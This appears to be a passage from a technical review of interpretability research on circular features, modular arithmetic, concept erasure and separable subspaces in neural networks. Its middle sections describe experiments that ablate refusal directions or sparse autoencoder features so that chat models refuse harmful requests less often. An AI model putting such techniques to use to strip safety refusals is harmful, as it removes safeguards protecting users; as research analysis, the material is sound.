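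Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, steered the same model at layer 2, which leaves more layers to process the change. The output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. They argue that the output changed smoothly at layer 28 because activations near the end of the network translate almost directly into output probabilities.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether activations that fall between those for neighbouring days represent the time of day. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this, but the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts.

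Almost all (99.8%) of the variation with clock time was outside the weekday plane, and the main axis of that variation met the plane at 88 degrees. Steering halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size along the late-versus-early direction, with its component in the weekday plane removed, changed the predicted hour by 1 to 2 hours. Steering the day therefore has almost no effect on the predicted time, which is half of a double dissociation between the weekday plane and the nearly perpendicular time axis.

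### Frequencies as units in small networks

Circles were already familiar from small networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as days do. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The network represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113, for a few whole numbers k called frequencies. Each frequency arranges the 113 numbers around its own circle. For each possible answer c, the network computes a score that is approximately a weighted sum, over frequencies, of

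cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

Every term is largest when c is the correct answer. One frequency would give only a narrow margin. With k = 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 still gets 99.8% of the maximum. Adding the terms for several frequencies widens the margin, because different frequencies give high values to different wrong answers.

This network relied on five frequencies, and 433 of its 512 neurons responded mainly to one of them. Ablating any of the five from the output scores raised the loss substantially, while ablating any other frequency did not. The five frequencies correspond to ten directions in the space of neuron activations, a sine and a cosine for each. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, which was already tiny. Removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of random guessing.

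The sine and cosine directions are not units in the same way. Without the sine terms in the formula above, the score for c is a sum of terms cos(w(a + b))cos(wc), which is the same for c and 113 − c. The clock-face problem then recurs. When the correct answer is 30, the idealised network gives 83 the same score.

The network's computation splits into whole frequencies, but even these are not separate concepts, because all five contribute to the same answer. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) repeated the ablations in networks trained with two different learning rules, using randomly chosen frequencies as a control, and again found that the networks relied on a small set. The split is less clean for subtraction, where *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports several frequencies outside the main set whose removal still harms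 performance.

### Modes that appear only in the right coordinates

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, looked for frequencies in how a network changes during training. Xu took 20 successive updates to the attention weights of a small transformer and computed their singular value decomposition. The few leading directions that stand out from the rest form what Xu calls the spectral edge. These directions are perpendicular to each other in the space of weights, not activations.

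To find out what such a direction does, Xu moved the weights slightly along it and measured how much the activation changed for every pair of inputs. Xu then grouped the pairs, for example by their sum, and measured the concentration, which is the share of the pattern that a single frequency explained. The concentration would be 0.021 if all frequencies contributed equally.

Multiplication needs a different grouping. Modulo 97, every number except zero is a power of 5, and its exponent is called its discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents, so 5¹ × 5² = 5³, which is 125, or 28 modulo 97. Multiplication is therefore also a kind of addition on a circle, but with the numbers in a different order.

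| Task, modulo 97 | Pairs grouped by | Strongest frequencies of the three leading directions | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Sum | 26, 26 and 25 | 0.16 to 0.40 |
| Multiplication | Product | Scattered | At most 0.11 |
| Multiplication | Sum of discrete logarithms | 29 for all three | Up to 0.32 |
| Subtraction | Difference | 16, 6 and 32 | About 0.16 |
| x² + y² | Several groupings tried | None dominant | About 0.10 to 0.15 |

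For multiplication, changing only the grouping raised the leading direction's concentration from 0.054 to 0.32. But applying discrete logarithms to the addition network cut its concentration to between a fifth and a third of its earlier value. Someone who tried only ordinary sums and products would conclude that the multiplication network had no clean mode.

For subtraction and x² + y², the leading directions were no more concentrated than lower-ranked ones. Xu tried five kinds of coordinates for x² + y² without finding a dominant frequency. Combinations of the features for addition and multiplication explained 16% of the variance, so part of the structure may come from combining the two operations. Other coordinates might still reveal a clean mode, but the decomposition provides no way to choose which ones to try.

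The three leading spectral axes in the addition result are perpendicular, but they have nearly the same main frequency, so they should not be counted as three separate modes. Even the most concentrated pattern has 60% of its power outside its main frequency. The activation changes were also spread over about 40 of the 128 dimensions, so these modes are patterns across inputs rather than single directions in activation space.

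### What counts as the unit

One objection is that a circle is still linear. It lies in a plane, a linear map can read its coordinates, and any point on it is a sum of two vectors. Engels and colleagues also call the circles linear, because each lies in a small linear subspace. They deny only that the subspace is one-dimensional. Their revised version of superposition treats an activation as a sum of a few features, each with its own subspace of one or more dimensions. The subspaces of different features are nearly orthogonal.

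The seven states that Gupta and colleagues found suggest another linear description, with one direction for each day. These directions would overlap heavily, so adding one unit along Monday's direction would also raise the readings for Tuesday and Sunday by 0.62 and lower those for Thursday and Friday by 0.90. The description is valid, but it does not give seven parts that a researcher can change separately. The plane is the better unit for that purpose, and the useful question is whether changing the position within it affects anything outside it.

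Engels and colleagues also sketch a definition of reducibility based on what the network computes. Roughly, a subspace is reducible if it splits into two perpendicular parts and the network gives the same answer when it processes them separately and adds the outputs. They did not adopt this as their main definition because it depends on a chosen set of prompts, which rules out an open-ended search. The two definitions can give different results. In the earlier network that computes a AND b, if two coin flips set the inputs, a and b are statistically independent, so the pair is reducible by the first definition. It is not reducible by the second, because processing a = 1 and b = 1 separately gives 0 + 0, while processing them together gives 1.

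## Two orthogonal refusal directions that affect each other

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and refusal has become a common test case for claims about directions. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal. They found it by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Adding this direction made models refuse harmless requests, and ablating it suppressed refusal of harmful ones. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, then found other directions that control refusal, including some orthogonal to the first. They could test independence more directly than the studies in the earlier sections, by ablating one direction and tracking the other through the rest of the network.

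### Ablating one direction and tracking the other

Call the mean-difference direction m and the second direction r, with r·m = 0. Wollschläger and colleagues ran a model on 128 harmful requests, first normally and then with m ablated at every layer and position. At each layer they measured how strongly the activation expressed r, using the cosine similarity

cos(r, x) = (r·x)/|x|

where |x| is the length of the activation x. They took x at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. Then they swapped the roles of the two directions.

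Ablating m weakened the expression of r in the later layers, and ablating r weakened the expression of m. If the two directions were independent, ablating one would leave the other's cosine unchanged at every layer. Additional models, tested on a larger set of requests, also showed a strong effect on m. The influence can run both ways because the layers act in sequence, so the value of either direction at layer 10 can affect the value of the other at layer 15.

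### How later layers carry the effect

Ablating m does not itself change the projection onto r, so any difference in that projection between the normal and ablated runs must come from the outputs f(x) that the layers add to the residual stream. If x is the activation a layer receives in the normal run and x′ the one it receives in the ablated run, the layer contributes

r·f(x′) − r·f(x)

to the difference, and these contributions add up from layer to layer.

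Wollschläger and colleagues attribute such indirect influence to the network's nonlinear transformations, but a linear layer could produce it too. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W. Removing m from x changes the output along r by −(m·x)(r·Wm). If x has a component of 4 along m and r·Wm is 0.5, the output along r falls by 2. This can happen because orthogonality makes r·m zero but doesn't constrain r·Wm. In a nonlinear layer, the size of the effect also depends on the rest of x.

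Both directions also control refusal, so ablating either one changes the reply the model is about to give. Activations near the output partly reflect that reply, so this change alone might weaken the other direction there. The experiment does not test an unrelated perpendicular direction for comparison, so it does not show whether refusal directions affect each other unusually strongly.

### Normalisation as a source of coupling

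Transformers also normalise activations, usually before each layer, by dividing them by a number proportional to their length. (Some versions subtract the mean of the entries first.) Changing an activation along one direction can therefore change its normalised component along any other, including perpendicular ones. Take the activation (3, 4), with m along the first axis and r along the second. Its length is 5, so scaling it to length one gives (0.6, 0.8). Ablating m leaves (0, 4), which scales to (0, 1). The normalised second coordinate rises from 0.8 to 1.0, although the ablation changed only the first coordinate. A neuron that responds only when this normalised coordinate exceeds 0.9 would be inactive before the ablation and active after it.

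The effect is smaller when m makes up less of the activation. If the activation has a cosine of 0.2 with m, ablating m raises the activation's cosine with any direction perpendicular to m by about 2%.

This arithmetic can only move a cosine away from zero, so it cannot explain why the expression of r weakened. Later computation must have lowered the cosine by more than normalisation raised it. However, a lower cosine does not always mean a smaller projection. If later layers add 5 units in a third direction, the ablated activation becomes (0, 4, 5). Its cosine with r is 0.62, below the original 0.8, but its projection onto r is still 4. The next layer's input is the normalised activation, so it still receives a weaker signal along r.

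Normalisation can be a large source of error in experiments that treat components as separate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads and found that the rest of the network often compensated for part of the lost effect. They attribute a substantial share of this compensation, possibly 30%, to normalisation alone. A head's output often points the same way as the rest of the activation, so removing it makes the activation shorter, and normalisation then scales up what remains. For one head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head mattered most, this scaling up occurred 91% of the time when its output was replaced with output from unrelated text, and every time when it was replaced with zero.

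A small change in scale can hide much of a head's contribution. Suppose the correct next word has a score of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5. Ablating the head leaves 14.5, but if normalisation then scales everything up by 2%, the score becomes 14.79. It has fallen by only 0.21 instead of 0.5.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measured the coupling at the final normalisation step. A standard approximation that holds the scale fixed was off by an average of 49% when estimating the direct effects of attention heads. The error was zero in a version of the model fine-tuned to work without normalisation.

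### A stricter definition of independence

Because orthogonality did not guarantee independence, Wollschläger and colleagues proposed a stricter condition. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent under ablation, with respect to a model's activations in a set of layers, if both of these equations hold at every layer in the set:

cos(x, λ) = cos(x with μ ablated, λ)

cos(x, μ) = cos(x with λ ablated, μ)

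Here x is the layer's activation in a normal run. In the ablated version, the layer adds its output to the previous layer's ablated activation, and the direction is then removed again. The comparison therefore includes effects that build up across layers.

Perpendicular directions generally cannot meet this condition exactly. In the (3, 4) example, ablation changes the other direction's cosine before any later layer runs. If an activation has a cosine of 0.2 with each of two directions, the directions need an overlap of about 0.02 to cancel this effect. The required overlap varies between prompts, so in practice the condition can hold only approximately.

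Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions that control refusal and are approximately independent of each other. In Gemma 2 2B, they found one such direction for which ablating either it or the mean-difference direction barely affected the other. They then found several more, each approximately independent of the mean-difference direction and of all those found before it. Every one influenced refusal far more than a random direction did, but those found later tended to have weaker effects. The model may have only a few such directions, or the search may become harder because each new direction must be independent of more of them. Results also varied considerably between runs, so the researchers trained five candidates for each new direction and kept the one with the strongest effect. The results are therefore better evidence that approximate independence is possible than that the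 network is organised around these particular directions.

### What the definition leaves out

The definition applies to a chosen set of activations, which here came from harmful requests. Two directions could be independent on those prompts but interact on others. Increases on some prompts and decreases on others can also offset each other in an average over 128 prompts.

The main analysis uses only the last token of the prompt, although attention can carry an effect to other positions. According to an appendix, the search averaged over all the tokens in a request but not those in the answer. The search also excluded the last 10% of layers, because enforcing independence close to the output constrained the model's answers too much.

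Cosine similarity reduces an activation with thousands of entries to one number, which could stay the same while everything perpendicular to λ changed. The definition would also miss changes to a concept that needs more than one direction, such as the day of the week. It covers only ablation, so it does not imply that adding μ leaves λ unchanged.

Most importantly, the definition of representational independence concerns how strongly a direction is expressed, not what the network does with it. In the small network that computes a AND b, ablating a leaves the projection onto b intact but stops b from affecting the output. Neither equation tests for this interaction. Separability requires both the content of the other direction and its downstream effect to stay the same, and representational independence covers only the content.

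### Whether combined effects reveal separate mechanisms

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for evidence of separate mechanisms by ablating several of the independent directions together. They reason that if the directions were different views of one mechanism, removing a second should add little once the first is gone. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect on refusal grew with each added direction, though by smaller amounts after the fourth. As a control, they ablated several mean-difference directions from different layers, which was no more effective than ablating one. This makes it unlikely that removing more directions is enough by itself to increase the effect.

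However, a single mechanism could also explain why the combined ablation has a larger effect. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two readings, p and q, exceeds 2. One request has readings of 1.5 and 1.5, and another has 2.5 and 2.5. Ablating p changes only the first answer, while ablating both p and q changes both answers.

Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, makes this objection to a similar inference in psychology. Two experimental factors with additive effects on one measure, such as reaction time, may act on separate processes or on two inputs to the same process. Stronger evidence requires at least two measures. The criterion in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, which is close to double dissociation, is that one factor changes part A but not part B, and another changes B but not A.

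The cosines provide further measures, which suggest that the network's readings along the independent directions can change separately. They do not show whether those readings then feed separate mechanisms or a shared one.

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) measured two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, which refuses both harmful requests and questions about itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" For each kind, they found a direction that separates those prompts from ordinary questions. The angle between the two directions was about 75 degrees. They then removed 250 sparse autoencoder features associated with each direction at layer 20.

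| Features removed | Harmful requests refused (%) | Questions about itself refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Associated with harm | 55 | 100 |
| Associated with self-reference | 95 | 35 |

This looks like a double dissociation between directions that are not perpendicular, but the evidence is limited. Each category had only 10 to 20 test prompts. In the bottom row, the model mostly replaced formal refusals with softer deflections and did not clearly disclose more. At layer 31, removing the harm features also affected answers to questions about the model itself. Khindkar and Povarova consider two explanations: separate circuits, or separate classifiers that feed a shared refusal stage. They favour separate circuits because the two effects appear at different depths. But two classifiers could also act at different depths, and a shared final stage would produce the overlap at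 layer 31.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) also suggests a shared stage. The researchers computed directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of unanswerable and incomplete requests. Most pairs had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and several were nearly orthogonal. Yet adding any of the directions increased refusals of every kind in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal. Ablation separated the categories better. After the direction for safety refusals was removed, the model still refused 30% to 50% of the prompts in several other categories.

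Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* that one direction was enough to control safety refusals in two models, and that several different directions worked about equally well. Adding more directions made little difference because the single directions were already close to the maximum effect. The directions in Wollschläger and colleagues' combined ablations were weaker individually, which left more room for added directions to have an effect. Both results are compatible with several inputs converging on one refusal stage.

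### The axes of a change made by safety training

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied how directions contribute to such a stage by examining what safety training changes. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse a wider range of harmful requests and compared its activations before and after. For each layer, they fitted a linear map x → Wx + b that predicts the new activation from the old one. The matrix W − I, where I is the identity matrix, describes how the change depends on the original activation. Its singular value decomposition gives input directions ordered by the size of the change. These directions are perpendicular because the decomposition always produces perpendicular directions, whatever the matrix.

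One direction dominated in most layers, and in the later layers its projection predicted refusal well. To find what influences it, Pan and colleagues used relevance propagation, which divides a later quantity into contributions from earlier ones. The table gives the average contributions from four directions at layer 14 to the dominant direction at layer 25. A negative number means the earlier direction weakens the later one.

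| Direction at layer 14 | Text that activates it most in an example | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (dominant) | "divisive", "ideologies" | 0.517 |
| 2nd | "Imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | −0.108 |
| 5th | Pieces of the name "ChatGPT" | 0.094 |
| 6th | "happy", "help", "Imagine" | 0.086 |

The dominant direction at layer 25 depends mainly on the dominant direction at layer 14. The smaller directions adjust it, apparently responding more to a request's phrasing than to its subject.

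These contributions are only estimates of influence, so Pan and colleagues also suppressed most of the smaller directions, except any that closely tracked harmfulness. The projection onto the dominant direction moved away from its usual value for harmful requests, and the model refused less often. Surprisingly, the projection also moved further from its value for harmless requests, so the suppression did not simply make the model represent harmful requests as harmless.

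Some of this influence may come from overlap between directions at different layers. The directions are perpendicular within each layer, but a direction at layer 14 can overlap with one at layer 25. The residual stream carries activations forward, so part of what Pan and colleagues removed at an earlier layer may already have lain along the later dominant direction. The experiment does not separate this overlap from the effect of computation in the layers between.

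### Influence between cooperating parts

Two directions that affect each other are not separable as defined in the first section, because changing one changes the content of the other. They could still be modular in some sense, just as a smoke detector and a sprinkler are separate parts even though disconnecting the detector stops the sprinkler from turning on during a fire.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* describes two relevant definitions. James Woodward's requires that one can intervene on a variable without disrupting the functional relationships among the others. The sprinkler meets this condition because it still works when someone triggers it by hand. Herbert Simon's near-decomposability requires only that the components within a part of the system interact more, and more strongly, with each other than with anything outside that part.

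Woodward's condition is easy to meet in a neural network if the variables are whole activations, because ablation doesn't change the weights and later layers still apply the same function to whatever they receive. It is harder to meet if the variables are a few directions, because the relationship between two of them may depend on thousands of others. Simon's condition is a matter of degree. Pan and colleagues' estimates give it some support, since the dominant direction's contribution to its later counterpart is nearly five times the size of any other in the table, although many small contributions could still add up to a large one.

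Some influence between directions is desirable. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows (2026)* reports that in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the direction for whether a request is harmful has a cosine of only 0.16 with the downstream refusal direction. If the model refuses because it recognises harm, ablating the harmfulness direction should weaken the refusal direction. Representational independence would mean that refusal did not depend on the harmfulness direction.

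To test whether ablating m only removes an input to r, a researcher could ablate m, restore r to its normal value at each layer, and check whether r again has its usual effect on the output. If it does not, the network uses the two directions in combination, as it does a and b in the AND example.

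## Rotations compared with general linear maps

The refusal experiments showed that perpendicular directions can affect each other. Two functions may also be separable even when no perpendicular subspaces separate them, and directional ablation can miss such cases.

### Writing along one direction and reading along another

A network can write a concept along one direction and read it along another. Suppose one layer represents concept a by adding a times (1, 0) to the activation, and concept b by adding b times (1, 1). The activation is then

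x = a(1, 0) + b(1, 1) = (a + b, b)

The two writing directions are only 45 degrees apart, but a later layer can recover both values exactly. The inner product of x with (1, −1) is a, and with (0, 1) it is b. Each reading direction is perpendicular to the other concept's writing direction, so neither concept interferes with reading the other.

To remove a cleanly, a researcher can read its value and subtract exactly what the first layer wrote:

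x′ = x − (1, 0)((1, −1)·x) = (b, b)

This is an oblique projection, which measures along one direction and subtracts along another. Directional ablation is an orthogonal projection, which uses the same direction for both steps. The table compares them for a = 3 and b = 2.

| Intervention | Activation | Reading of a | Reading of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 2) | 3 | 2 |
| Oblique projection | (2, 2) | 0 | 2 |
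| Orthogonal ablation of (1, 0) | (0, 2) | −2 | 2 |
| Orthogonal ablation of (1, −1) | (3.5, 3.5) | 0 | 3.5 |

Ablating (1, 0) also removes the part of b along that axis, so the reading of a becomes −b instead of zero. Ablating (1, −1) sets the reading of a to zero but adds a/2 to the reading of b.

No other orthogonal projection would work. To set one reading to zero for every activation and preserve the other, the projection must remove the first reading direction entirely and keep all of the second. An orthogonal projection keeps only what is perpendicular to what it removes, so it can do both only if the two directions are perpendicular.

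Oblique projections are more sensitive to error than orthogonal ones. If the writing directions in this example were an angle θ apart, the projection could lengthen a vector by a factor of up to 1/sin θ. This factor is 1.4 at 45 degrees but 57 at one degree, so small errors in an activation can become large when the writing directions are nearly parallel.

### Erasing a concept from a frozen network

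Some methods for erasing concepts already use oblique projections. The method in *LEACE* (2023) is designed to stop any linear classifier from predicting a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. The paper illustrates it with the geometry above (with the coordinates swapped), where a and b are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Erasing a by orthogonal projection changes the activation by a mean squared distance of 2, compared with 1 for the oblique projection.

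*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds the requirement that removing a concept should preserve the activations' covariance with a chosen second property. Removing gender from a representation of job applicants' CVs, for example, may damage predictions of their professions, because gender and profession are correlated. The paper's method, SPLICE, meets this requirement while removing all covariance between the activations and the unwanted concept. LEACE already does both if the covariance directions of the concept and the property are perpendicular after whitening, but it isn't enough for them to be perpendicular before whitening.

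Holstege and colleagues also prove that if two projections remove the same subspace but keep different ones, a linear classifier retrained on either output makes the same predictions, provided the training has a unique solution and no penalty on the size of the weights. In the example, a new classifier can learn to read b from either (b, b) or (0, b). A frozen network still uses its old reading direction for a, (1, −1), which gives 0 for (b, b) and −b for (0, b). Retraining a classifier after an ablation can therefore hide damage that the ablation would do to the frozen network.

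Both methods rely on covariances in the data, which may not match the directions a network writes along. If a and b are correlated, the activation's covariance with a is a mixture of (1, 0) and (1, 1). Removing that mixture erases the statistical association with a but also changes the reading of b.

### Three nested families of maps

Saha and colleagues test how flexible a map must be to separate two functions. In their double dissociation test, a matrix Q turns an activation into blocks for functions A and B, plus a residual block for everything else. They consider three families of maps:

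- A reordering of the neurons, so that each block consists of whole neurons.
- A rotation, so that the blocks correspond to perpendicular subspaces.
- An invertible map, which allows oblique subspaces. Its condition number, the ratio between the most and the least that Q stretches any vector, must stay within a limit.

Each family includes the previous one. In the example above, the invertible map with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) turns (a + b, b) into (a, b). Setting the first entry to zero and then applying the inverse map gives the oblique projection. This map has a condition number of about 2.6, compared with 1 for any rotation.

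Using an invertible map is equivalent to choosing a different inner product. Park and colleagues chose a different inner product for word vectors, but Saha and colleagues train the map to separate two particular functions.

For recurrent networks, which update the same set of units at every time step, they train Q together with a linear readout from each block. The training objective requires block A to contain enough information for task A, and block B enough for task B. It does not require either block to exclude the other task, so ablation is a further test. They score the result with a double dissociation index:

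DDI = (smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy) − (larger of the two unintended drops)

If the result is negative, the index is zero. The index uses the smaller intended drop and the larger unintended drop, so a clean ablation cannot make up for a poor one.

### Separating tasks in recurrent networks

Saha and colleagues trained networks with 256 units on 11 tasks and tried to separate two of them that seem unrelated. One task requires the network to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other requires it to report the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus units, whose outputs are always positive, and others used tanh units, whose outputs range from −1 to 1.

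| Map | Index with tanh units | Index with softplus units |
|---|---|---|
| Single units, selected by how much they vary in each task | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Best reordering found by training | 0.08 | 0.59 to 0.73 |
| Rotation | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Invertible map | 0.47 | 0.70 |

In the softplus networks, selecting whole units was enough to separate the tasks clearly. In the tanh networks, selecting units failed completely, but a rotation achieved most of the separation that an invertible map did. The tasks in those networks occupied largely separate, perpendicular subspaces that did not line up with the units.

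Every rotation is an invertible map, so the best invertible map must score at least as high as the best rotation. The invertible map's slightly lower score with softplus units must therefore come from an imperfect search. The researchers saved the map regularly during training, kept the version that did best on a rough estimate of the index, and evaluated it on new trials. A low score for one family means only that this search found no good map, and one may still exist.

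A second experiment gives a clearer case of separation without right angles. Ten tanh networks each received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a signal indicating which one to report. Rotations gave an index near zero for every block size tested, from 2 to 50 dimensions. Invertible maps gave an average index of 0.277 with blocks of 15 dimensions. The table shows accuracy after ablating each block of an invertible map.

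| Ablated block | Motion accuracy (%) | Colour accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Motion | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| Colour | 84.6 | 55.8 |
| Residual | 72.4 | 72.0 |

The smaller intended drop is 31.4 points and the larger unintended drop is 3.6, so these averages give an index of 0.278. This result is stronger than it may seem, because the network chooses between two answers and guessing gives 50%. Even a perfect dissociation that reduced each task to guessing would score only about 0.37. Index values are therefore not directly comparable between tasks with different accuracies or chance levels.

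Removing the residual block lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points, so the two functions also share something. The motion and colour blocks depend on other parts of the network, even though each can fail without much harm to the other.

In the same networks, Saha and colleagues used linear regression to find the single direction that best predicted motion and the one that best predicted colour. These directions explained 77% and 76% of the variance, respectively, and were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of −0.03. But ablating either one changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. Neither direction was necessary on its own, evidently because the network also encoded the information elsewhere.

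Rotations failed even with blocks of the same size as those that worked for invertible maps, so the failure of a single direction doesn't seem to be only a matter of too few dimensions. For this task, the evidence suggests that the functions are separable, but not along perpendicular subspaces.

### Whether a flexible map can create the separation

An invertible map has more freedom than a rotation, so training one might create a separation that the network does not have. Saha and colleagues tested this with several controls in the motion and colour networks. In this comparison, the index averaged 0.261 for maps trained on the true targets, 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled targets, and 0.0009 for random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts.

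The method also failed where the functions overlap. In the 11-task networks, it did not separate the comparison of two stimuli from a version of the same task with a delay between the stimuli. Even with the most favourable settings, the index was no higher than 0.052. The result was the same when the comparison was paired with a version that required the network to ignore some of the stimuli.

A control with images gave a similar result. The researchers tried to separate the exact content of a handwritten digit's picture from the digit's category. This should be impossible, because anything that identifies the exact picture also identifies the digit. They found no double dissociation, although the method did separate the content of the same images from their artistic style.

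These controls make it unlikely that flexibility alone explains the results, but some of the maps were extreme. In a set of image experiments, condition numbers occasionally reached about 10,000. Two unit vectors forming the columns of a matrix with that condition number would be only about 0.01 degrees apart. A large condition number can also come from stretching whole blocks by different amounts, which is harmless in an ablation because the inverse map undoes it, so the angles between the subspaces would be more informative.

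### Tests on images and language

Saha and colleagues used a different training objective and test for pretrained image and language models. They trained each block to map inputs close together if they shared one property and differed in the other. In the image experiments, one block learned to match photographs of the same scene in different painting styles, and the other to match different scenes in the same style.

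The test set combined 100 scenes with 100 styles. For each image, the researchers found its 99 nearest neighbours within each block. Style selectivity is the share of neighbours with the same style in the style block, divided by the corresponding share in the content block. A value of 1 means the two shares are equal. Content selectivity is the equivalent ratio for content, with the blocks swapped. These are the results for Swin Base, an image transformer.

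| Map | Style selectivity | Content selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Invertible map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most other image models showed a similar pattern, but ResNets, an older family of convolutional networks, did not. In ResNet-50, even an invertible map gave selectivities of only about 1.2.

The language model experiments compared syntax with meaning. A sentence about whales breathing through blowholes can have the same structure as one about plants absorbing through roots, and two sentences describing a library can have the same meaning but different structures. The syntax test measured whether each block could find the one sentence with the same structure as a given sentence among 70 paraphrases. The meaning test measured whether each block could find one paraphrase among sentences with the same structure. A score of 0 means that both blocks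 retrieved the target equally often, and a score of 1 means that only the intended block did.

| Map | Syntax, Pythia 410M | Meaning, Pythia 410M | Syntax, GPT-2 XL | Meaning, GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Invertible map | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Saha and colleagues attribute the Pythia 410M figures to GPT-2 XL in their main text, but list them under Pythia 410M in their table and appendix. Whichever model the figures describe, a rotation recovered most of the separation for syntax. The scores for meaning may partly reflect shared vocabulary, since paraphrases often use the same words.

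These experiments are weaker evidence than those on recurrent networks because they did not measure how ablation changes the model's behaviour. They show that a linear map can sort information about style and content, or syntax and meaning, into different blocks, but not that the model uses the blocks separately. Saha and colleagues suggest removing the content block and checking whether this impairs object recognition but not judgements of texture.

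General invertible maps also have an advantage in retrieval that is unrelated to oblique subspaces. Unlike a rotation, they can shrink distracting variation within a block and so change which points are nearest neighbours. The increase in style selectivity from 7.2 to 16.1 could therefore come partly from rescaling.

### Finding perpendicular subspaces without labels

There is also reason to expect that rotations will often be enough. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) predicts that a transformer will give each conditionally independent factor behind its data its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. It proposes measuring how much the subspaces overlap and whether their effective dimensions add up. Measuring overlap tests perpendicularity more directly, because exact dimensions also add up for subspaces that share no direction but are not perpendicular.

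Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, derive a similar prediction from superposition. The previous word in a text cannot be both "the" and "a", so the directions for these two features can overlap without much interference. Features that often occur together need directions closer to perpendicular. Each group of mutually exclusive features should therefore share a subspace, and the subspaces of different groups should be perpendicular.

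They tested this in the small network that Elhage and colleagues used, with 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, with at most one feature from each group present at a time. After training, features from different groups had perpendicular directions, while the directions of features within a group overlapped. But when each group was absent 75% of the time, features from different groups rarely occurred together, and their directions overlapped slightly.

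Huang and Hahn find such subspaces in a real model by training a rotation and dividing the rotated coordinates into blocks. Their method, neighbour distance minimisation, trains the rotation to reduce the average distance between each activation and its nearest neighbour within each block. Suppose three features lie in the xy-plane and two others along the z-axis, and every activation combines one from each group. When projected onto the xy-plane, the activations fall on three lines, so most have close neighbours, but in the xz-plane the two groups mix and the activations spread out, so the distances are larger.

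The method starts with small blocks of equal size. During training, it measures the mutual information between blocks and merges pairs that remain too dependent on each other. Nearest-neighbour distances provide an estimate of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A rotation does not change the entropy of the whole activation, so lowering the entropies of the blocks makes them less dependent overall. A general invertible map could reduce every distance by shrinking the space, so it would need further constraints for this objective to work.

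Huang and Hahn tested the method in GPT-2 Small with five pieces of information that earlier studies had located, four used to identify an indirect object and one used to complete a range of years. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with its contents from a different prompt and measured how much the output changed. They then measured how unequal these effects were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and approaches 1 if only one subspace has any effect.

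| Source of the subspaces | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Neighbour distance minimisation | 0.71 |
| Clusters of sparse autoencoder features | 0.56 |
| Principal components (better of two orderings) | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Original neurons | 0.21 |

They chose the settings that scored best on these same tests, so 0.71 is somewhat optimistic. However, 22 of the 24 combinations they tried scored above the autoencoder clusters' 0.56, which was also the best of several results. In the test with years, replacing one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the total probability of valid answers by 29.7 percentage points. The next largest effect among the 13 subspaces was 5.4 points.

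A high Gini coefficient means that one subspace carries most of a piece of information, but that subspace might carry other information too. A second experiment came closer to showing a double dissociation. Huang and Hahn gave Qwen2.5-1.5B prompts that made a false claim, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then asked it to complete "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". The model repeated the false answer about 60% of the time.

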